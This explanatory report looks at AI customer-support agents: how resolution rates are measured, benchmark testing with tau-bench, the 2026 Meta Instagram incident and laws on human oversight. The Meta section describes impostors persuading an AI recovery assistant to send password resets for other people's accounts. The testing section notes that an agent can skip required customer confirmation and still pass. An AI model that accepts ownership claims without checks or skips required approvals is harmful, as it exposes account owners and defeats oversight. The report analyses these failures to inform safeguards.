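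Rolf Njor Jensen, technology chief of the Danish bank Lunar, said in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that AI finishes 80% of the bank's customer sessions without escalating them to a person.

Meta gave its AI more power over accounts when it launched its support assistant worldwide in March 2026. The assistant could take actions on Facebook, and later on Instagram, including resetting passwords and changing privacy and profile settings (Meta, 2026). It had also begun helping people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Its examples didn't include password resets, although a reset can give control of an account to whoever requests it.

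Companies seem more nervous about refunds. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that customers of Agentforce, Salesforce's software for building AI agents, have been reluctant to let AI take actions with financial consequences. One analyst described a fear that the AI would start refunding transactions in the middle of the night. The fear is reasonable, but a company can cap the loss by limiting total refunds per day, while the harm from a stolen account is much harder to cap.

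### What counts as "resolved"

Lunar's 80% is the share of sessions that ended without a human agent. It includes customers who got what they needed, but can also include those who gave up. Vendors have used similar definitions. When Intercom began charging for each conversation resolved by its support agent, Fin, it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more.

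Suppose 1,000 customers contact the online retailer's agent and 800 of the chats end without an employee stepping in. If 100 of those 800 customers give up and another 60 come back the next day with the same problem, the agent has solved 640 problems. The retailer could advertise a resolution rate of 80% when the true rate is 64%.

Wrong actions can also count as resolutions. A customer who is refunded $600 for a $60 lamp has no reason to keep chatting, nor does an impostor who has just been given access to someone else's account, and either might give the agent a top rating.

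Satisfaction scores are also hard to compare, because the AI passes the hardest cases to employees. Jensen says that 70% of the sessions the AI finishes get the highest rating in Lunar's own surveys, and that this is better than when employees answered everything. Those employees might have scored just as well on the easier 80%. A fair test would randomly assign similar customers to the AI or to an employee, and include the cases the AI escalates in its score.

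The retailer can learn more by counting how many customers return with the same problem within a week and by auditing a sample of the actions. These measures can conflict with ratings, as they did when Alibaba's AI agent took over some support chats.

### AI that advises staff

The best-known study of AI in support is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. It covers 5,172 support workers at a business software company. The company gave workers an assistant, built on an early OpenAI model, that suggested replies during chats. Workers could use, change or ignore each suggestion. They got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

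Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers worked faster and did better work. Workers who had the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled workers became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written. Customers also asked for a manager less often.

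Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas later found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at a meal delivery company. AI suggestions helped staff reply faster and improved customers' mood, with the largest gains among less experienced staff.

L'Oréal's 64% reduction in case handling time is a company figure and measures something different. In its discount example, much of the time was spent clicking through 15 screens. A better-designed discount page might have saved most of that time without any AI.

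These results are good evidence for letting AI draft replies. They are weaker evidence about approval, because the workers in the 2020s chat studies were talking to the customer themselves and knew the case before they saw the AI's suggestion. A reviewer who receives a finished refund request from an AI agent has to learn the case first. The studies also measured speed and customers' reactions, and a support worker can be fast and well liked while accepting bad suggestions. The retailer therefore can't use these studies to estimate its reviewers' catch rate.

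### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the usual example of a company that automated too much. It introduced an AI assistant in 2024, laid off staff and paused hiring, then returned to human customer service, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said the company had "overpivoted" on AI. She told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and an agent that couldn't handle complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off people who knew how the company worked.

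Klarna never switched the assistant off, though. In mid-2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide VIP service while AI handled the easy questions, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna was reportedly recruiting support workers from among its customers, who could log in when needed. By November 2025 the company said its AI did the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of that year, and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025, citing an earnings call).

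The employee figures are hard to interpret. Klarna first used the number 700 in early 2024, when the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, about two-thirds of the company's chats. That comes to about 3,300 conversations a month per employee, or roughly 150 every working day. Nobody could handle that many difficult payment disputes in a day, so many of the conversations must have been short, or Klarna must have assumed that an employee handles several at once.

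Klarna also disputes that service got worse. It reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the rollout, and said in late 2025 that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human staff. As with Lunar, the comparison is fair only if the AI and the staff received similar questions, and under Klarna's new arrangement they wouldn't.

So Klarna brought people back for some customers while giving AI more work overall. It has since extended its use of AI beyond support, opening a waiting list on November 17, 2026 for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. The assistant handles tasks such as returns and restaurant bookings and can buy products for the user, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). Buying the wrong coffee machine does more damage than giving a generic answer, but none of Klarna's published figures measure how often its AI takes a wrong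 action.

### Testing whether an agent follows company policy

Simulated customers let developers count an agent's wrong actions before those actions harm real customers. The most widely used test is *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents. Its retail version has an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's records. A second AI model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

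In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The customer's instructions are to choose whichever option saves more and to ask how much each would save. The right outcome is to return only the bottle, for $54.04, and tell the customer that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

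The scoring is automatic. The agent passes if the shop's final records exactly match the correct records and its messages contain the required facts, in this case the two amounts. The wording of its replies doesn't otherwise matter. This scoring works because Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have only one correct outcome under the policy. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions.

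Software enforces some of the policy. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many free bags a passenger gets in the airline version, where the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters. The test therefore mainly measures whether the agent follows rules that the software doesn't enforce.

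Its scoring can miss an agent's failure to get human approval. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step can still pass because the final records are the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this. A retailer that uses such a test should also check the order of events, or it may approve an agent that processes returns before the customer confirms them.

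### Success once and success every time

An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail at the same request the next time, because the agent's wording and the customer's vary. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

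Coding tests often report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, that chance is nearly 100% with eight attempts. This measure suits a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works. It doesn't suit the retailer, which needs each refund to be correct on the first attempt.

To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

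C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 80%.

The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. If it had had a 61% chance on each task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It did so about 25% of the time, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

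This difference affects whether a retailer can tell which requests need a person. If an agent fails mostly on exchanges that involve several items, the retailer can send those to employees and automate the rest, but it can't separate requests this way if the failures are spread evenly. In both cases, the expected number of mistakes depends on the success rate in single attempts.

### Where current models stand

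Scores on the original kind of test have risen a lot since 2024, but agents score lower on harder versions. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, completed 85% of text tasks across retail, airline and telecom support. Voice agents given spoken versions of the 278 tasks completed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. The researchers attribute 79% to 90% of the failures to the agents and the rest to the simulation.

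In another version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), an agent for an invented bank has to search a large collection of documents, rather than read a short policy, to find both the rules and the tools it can use. Earlier in 2026, Sierra reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement, which implies a best score of about 37%. By the start of December, the best score had reached 51.3%, according to the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page.

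| Test | Model | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, text (2024) | GPT-4o | About 61% |
| Airline, text (2024) | GPT-4o | About 35% |
| Retail, airline and telecom, text | GPT-5 | 85% |
| The same, voice, clear audio | Several voice agents | 31–51% |
| The same, voice, realistic conditions | Several voice agents | 26–38% |
| Banking, with a document search | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |

A failure in these tests isn't always harmful. An agent that wrongly refuses a $60 refund and one that pays it to the wrong customer both score zero, though the first mistake is much easier to fix. So a score of 51.3% doesn't mean the agent would do damage in nearly half of its conversations. The retailer would need to sort the failures into refusals, unfinished tasks and wrong actions before using them to set approval rules.

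The tests also have faults. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, says that the original still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one correct result, even after revisions, and that its method of combining scores overstates some models' performance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 165 of the tasks and found that the two groups behaved differently. An agent may therefore do better or worse with the retailer's customers than with simulated ones.

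These tests also barely cover the risk of impostors. The instructions give each simulated customer an identity, and the customer is generally who they say they are, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would treat an impostor.

### The Meta support assistant

On May 31, 2026, Meta discovered that outsiders were using an AI-assisted account recovery tool to get into other people's Instagram accounts. The tool helped locked-out users and could have a password reset link sent by email. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that a bug kept the system from checking whether the email address supplied belonged to the account, so the system sent reset links to addresses it should have rejected.

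The takeovers had started weeks earlier. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to April 17, 44 days before Meta discovered it. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, people on the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March.

The stolen accounts included that of John Bentivegna, the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Intruders also posted on the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017, although Meta disputes that they got into it this way. Others wanted the account names, because short ones can sell for large sums. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes sellers advertising apparently stolen names on Telegram.

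Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. It calls this count an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents showing that roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, of which about 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 had their user names changed. The intruders could have read private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta doesn't know what they looked at.

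Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it found the problem, canceled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. Spokesperson Andy Stone announced on June 1 that Meta had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. In 404 Media's *Hackers simply asked Meta AI to give them access*, victims said they had no way to reach a human.

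Meta decided to continue the wider program, leaving all products on and pausing one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe. It had a reason to continue, since it credits its automated support with a 30% rise in the number of users in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. But that figure has the same weakness as a resolution rate unless Meta confirmed that those users owned the accounts.

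Meta and its critics disagree about whether the AI was at fault. Meta says in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames separate code, while The Next Web blames a chatbot that accepted people's claims to own an account. The two explanations can both be true. The AI could not reliably judge identity, so Meta relied on ordinary software for that, and when the software failed, nothing else stopped the reset. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but an impostor can sound just like an owner who has lost access to an old email address.

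### What other safeguards would have done

An outside identity check, most simply a code sent to the email address or phone number already on the account, would have prevented most of the takeovers. The incident provides some evidence for this, because the intruders also requested resets for accounts with two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but couldn't get into them. Even a code sent by text message would probably have been enough, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

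Some of the people who need account recovery can't pass the check because they have lost access to their old email address and phone. If Meta refused all of them, it would lock out many real owners for good, so those cases need a slower process.

A delay could be part of that process. If Meta had waited 24 hours before acting on any reset sent to a new address, and had notified the owner at the old one, some owners would have objected in time. The security researcher Jane Wong, who lost an account, had noticed several attempts to reset its password during the previous day. A notice about the Obama White House account might have gone unread, because nobody had used the account for nine years. And a notice helps only if the owner can stop the change without logging in or persuading the same AI assistant. The delay would also hurt an owner whose account had already been stolen, since the thief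 could keep using it for another day.

An alert on unusual volume could have ended the breach sooner, though not in time to save the first victims. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days. If the takeovers had come at a steady rate and an alert had stopped them after one day, Meta would have lost about 460 accounts. They probably didn't, because Krebs on Security reports that word began to spread on several Telegram channels on May 31. An alert on total password resets might have missed a small early rise because millions of people use Instagram.

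A better alert would have counted only resets sent to an address that wasn't on the account. Meta's software was supposed to reject all of these, so a single one would have revealed the bug. The retailer can likewise search each night for refunds to a card that wasn't used for the purchase. If its software is supposed to block these refunds, any result means that the rule has stopped working.

The value of a human reviewer would have depended on the information on their screen. A reviewer who saw only a polite request from someone claiming to own the account would have had little reason to refuse. If reviewers had caught half of the false requests, impostors would still have taken about 10,000 accounts. Showing the old and new email addresses side by side would have made the mismatch obvious, but software can make that comparison at lower cost. People are more useful when owners can't pass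 the standard check, because a reviewer could examine other evidence, such as an identity document, if Meta gave them enough time.

### People on the help desk

The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making such a change. Many would have, but help-desk staff get deceived too. In July 2025, the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the technology company that had run its help desk, accusing it of giving a hacker access to Clorox's network in August 2023. According to the complaint, Cognizant's staff gave new passwords to a caller posing as a Clorox employee without asking for proof of identity, although Clorox had given them a procedure for checking it. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for limited help-desk work, which it had performed reasonably, and that Clorox was responsible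 for its own security.

The case shows that replacing Meta's AI with people wouldn't have removed the risk. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, makes the same comparison and calls AI bots "equally eager to help". But neither incident shows how often false requests succeed. To know whether people or AI systems are easier to deceive, a company would have to count how many false requests each receives and refuses. The retailer could do this by having testers pose as customers locked out of their accounts and send the same requests to its employees and its agent.

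Employees and software also fail on different scales. When an employee skips a check, only the customers that employee handles are affected, and a colleague may refuse the next caller. Faulty software accepts every request of the same kind, at any hour, until someone fixes it. Meta's fault lasted at least 44 days. However, Meta could correct it for everyone with one change to the code, whereas a company whose staff skip checks has to retrain each of them, and they may still forget.

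When the account system itself requires a code, neither an employee nor an AI agent can be tricked into skipping it.

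## When does the law require a person?

The main European and Californian laws on automated decisions apply to decisions with significant consequences, such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee. They don't generally require a person to approve an ordinary refund. From January 1, 2027, a California law will help customers of large companies reach a human support worker, but it won't require that worker to approve the AI's actions.

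People often confuse three legal duties. Suppose the online retailer's AI agent is about to close a customer's account for suspected fraud. If the law requires a person to decide, an employee must consider the case before the account closes. If the law requires a person to review the decision on request, the agent can close the account, but an employee must review the case if the customer objects. If the law only requires a person to be reachable, the customer can talk to an employee, who may have no power to reopen the account.

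### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

A $60 refund rarely affects anyone that much. Closing an account often does, since EU privacy regulators treat canceling a contract as a legal effect. Refusing a legally owed refund is harder to classify, because the sum may be small but the customer has a right to it.

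Article 22 describes a right, but courts treat it as a ban, so it protects people who never invoke it. A company may decide without a person only if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still provide a person on request and let the customer give their side and contest the decision. A retailer that relied on the contract would have to show that deciding without a person was necessary, and not just cheaper.

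### When a score is already a decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

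The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal, because the bank wouldn't know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't count as having decided anything.

Suppose the retailer buys fraud scores from a vendor, and its employees close nearly every account that scores above 90. The vendor may then be making the decisions, even though an employee clicks the button. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which this happens. It also concerned two separate companies, so it's less clear how it applies to an agent and a reviewer at the same company.

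A high approval rate doesn't show whether employees review recommendations carefully, so the retailer should record what they looked at and which recommendations they rejected. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, which would be hard for a retailer without such records.

EU regulators say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

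Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments. According to AK Europa (2026), an Austrian labor organization that opposes the change, the package would replace the general ban with rules that make automated decisions easier. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the member states and Parliament agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies.

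### Britain and California rely more on appeals

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened this part of it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, UK companies have been able to make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

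A British retailer can therefore let its agent close accounts without asking anyone, as long as it offers those safeguards. In the EU, the same retailer would first have to show that an exception applied.

Under the UK act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The act doesn't set a minimum review time or require reviewers to reject a certain share of cases.

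California's privacy agency has a more detailed test. Its regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person does three things:

- knows how to interpret the software's output and use it in the decision
- analyzes that output along with any other relevant information
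- has the authority to make or change the decision

An employee who sees only a fraud score and an "approve" button would fail this test because they have nothing else to analyze. An employee who reads every file would also fail if only a manager could overrule the software.

Companies that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain the result on request and usually let people opt out. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. These rules don't cover most retail refunds, but they could cover an agent that decides who can pay for a $400 coffee machine in installments.

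### Dismissal and discipline in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a law on automated decisions about employees, on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027. HR Dive reports that he had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" and overly broad restrictions.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output. If that person finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it, the employer can't use it for the decision.

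For example, the retailer might use an AI model to grade the employees who review refunds. If the model recommended dismissing someone for approving too many bad refunds, a manager would have to check the case before the retailer acted on the recommendation. The retailer would also have to tell the employee in writing that it had relied primarily on the model and that a person had corroborated the result. If the employee asked, the retailer would have to describe the employee's own data.

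The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. As introduced, it required "independent verification", according to *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The final version lets the person corroborate a result with the same data the software used. A manager could confirm that the reviewer had approved 40 flagged refunds without checking whether the flags were right. The law also doesn't define "primarily", although in an enforcement case the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with the cost of paying managers to review cases carefully.

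According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), one other law signed the same day bars lawyers from fully handing core legal work to AI, and another protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgment when patient care involves AI tools.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions the risk of automation bias. Companies that use these systems must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

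Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. An overseer who watches the system and can step in may be enough, if that suits the risk. But when software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the system works. The developer and the company using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

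Under the original text, these duties began on August 2, 2026 for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states committed to approving the compromise if Parliament adopted it at first reading. A company with a high-risk system should confirm the date in the published amendment, because under the original text its duties have already begun.

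Ordinary customer support isn't on the high-risk list, so an agent that tracks parcels and pays refunds doesn't need Article 14 oversight or logs. The agent would be high-risk if it also assessed whether customers are creditworthy, though detecting financial fraud is an explicit exception to the credit category. The AI model that grades the retailer's refund reviewers might also be high-risk, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating employees. Even an ordinary support agent has to tell customers that they're dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

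### A right to reach a person

California's AB 1609, which Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, requires large companies to give customers access to human support. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, whether or not they use AI, and protects customers whose account address is in California. The retailer in these examples pays about $11 million in refunds a year, so the law would cover it only if refunds were less than about 2% of its revenue.

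Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours, on every platform where it provides customer service. The company must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. A company can't present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that it's a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

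The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. "Good faith" means using commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so a company that responds slowly one afternoon hasn't necessarily broken the law. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies or other events outside the company's control. It exempts hospitals' healthcare communications, credit reporting agencies, lines for business customers, and some telephone and water services that already comply with state rules.

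Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each customer who waits too long counts as a separate violation. If so, the penalties for making 100 customers wait too long could total up to $995,000.

None of this requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions. The agent can issue a wrong refund or change an account's email address without human review, and the company still complies if customers can reach an employee. That employee doesn't need any power to change the outcome, because the law defines a customer service agent as someone who provides service or support.

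AB 1609 covers paid services but excludes those with a free option, so it would probably not have helped the Instagram users who lost their accounts in 2026 and couldn't reach a human at Meta.

### The argument over AB 1609

Lawmakers changed the bill considerably before passing it. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) includes summaries of each version.

| | Early 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
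| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | A good-faith effort at 15 minutes, or an appointment |
| Telephone support | Certain companies had to offer it | Companies without it don't have to add it |
| Complaints | Companies needed a process for customers who couldn't reach a person | No such requirement |
| Further rules | The attorney general could write them | No such power |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 for a pattern of violations | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |

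A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. It argued in a letter that AI tools leave customers in repetitive loops and that their spread threatens support workers' jobs (reprinted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Customer service chatbots*, 2026). The office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), said that delays in reaching a person can affect access to medication, healthcare and utilities.

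Surveys support the claim that customers want to talk to a person. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos paper in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a business executive's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. These are opinions about chatbots in general, and some predate the current models. They don't show how often a human would have solved the problem.

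Business groups objected mainly to the cost. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state's chamber of commerce and its allies, warned of significant operational and compliance costs, and possibly worse service and higher prices. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the earlier five-minute limit too rigid. The option of an appointment addresses much of that criticism, but a customer with an urgent problem may have to wait until the next business day.

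The chamber's objection to time pressure is more relevant to safety. It argued in the spring that strict limits would rush support workers, cause errors and compromise data security. An employee with a queue of waiting customers has a reason to skip identity checks, and Clorox accused its help-desk contractor of skipping them. The April version excluded cases where time pressure could increase fraud. The final law has no such exception, but its deadlines require only a good-faith effort to connect the customer, not to finish the case. An employee can still take as long as needed to check the customer's identity.

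Software companies are already adapting. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to a person into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for AI conversations that a human finishes. This removes one reason for a vendor to keep customers away from staff.

### Who pays for an AI's mistake

The best-known ruling on a support chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travelers after a grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

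Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

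Later rulings have mostly been consistent with it. Two weeks afterwards, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held the operator of a business information website responsible for a false entry that its software had created without human involvement. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software had screened applications for employers. The judge had not yet decided whether Workday had discriminated, but the ruling shows that a vendor may share the liability.

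The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case that became public in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the promise didn't bind the developer and that the developer had taken reasonable care. The retailer's agent is closer to Air Canada's chatbot because the retailer uses it to speak to customers about the retailer's own refunds.

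California has also barred a version of Air Canada's defense. Since January 2026, under a law called AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

If the agent instead makes a mistake in the customer's favor, such as refunding $600 for a $60 lamp, the retailer can usually demand the extra $540 back, because the law in many countries lets people recover money they paid by mistake. A customer who spent the money in good faith may have a defense. The retailer also bears the loss if the sum is too small to pursue.

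### Does human approval change liability?

Adding a human reviewer rarely spares the company the loss, because employers are generally liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work. If a reviewer had approved the Air Canada chatbot's answer before it went out, Moffatt would still have relied on a false statement from the airline.

Where liability depends on carelessness, a record of competent review may also help show that the company took reasonable care, but a record of someone approving hundreds of cases an hour may suggest that it didn't. In some tests, reviewers miss most bad actions. Meaningful review can also take a decision outside Article 22 or California's privacy regulations, which changes the company's duties but doesn't excuse the mistake.

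The customer's own approval can matter more. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which companies can make contracts through automated systems even if no person reviews the terms. A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with such a system can cancel the resulting contract if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. For example, a customer who types "11 lamps" instead of "1 lamp" can probably cancel under this rule if the agent places the order at once, but not if the agent first shows the quantity and total price and the customer confirms them.
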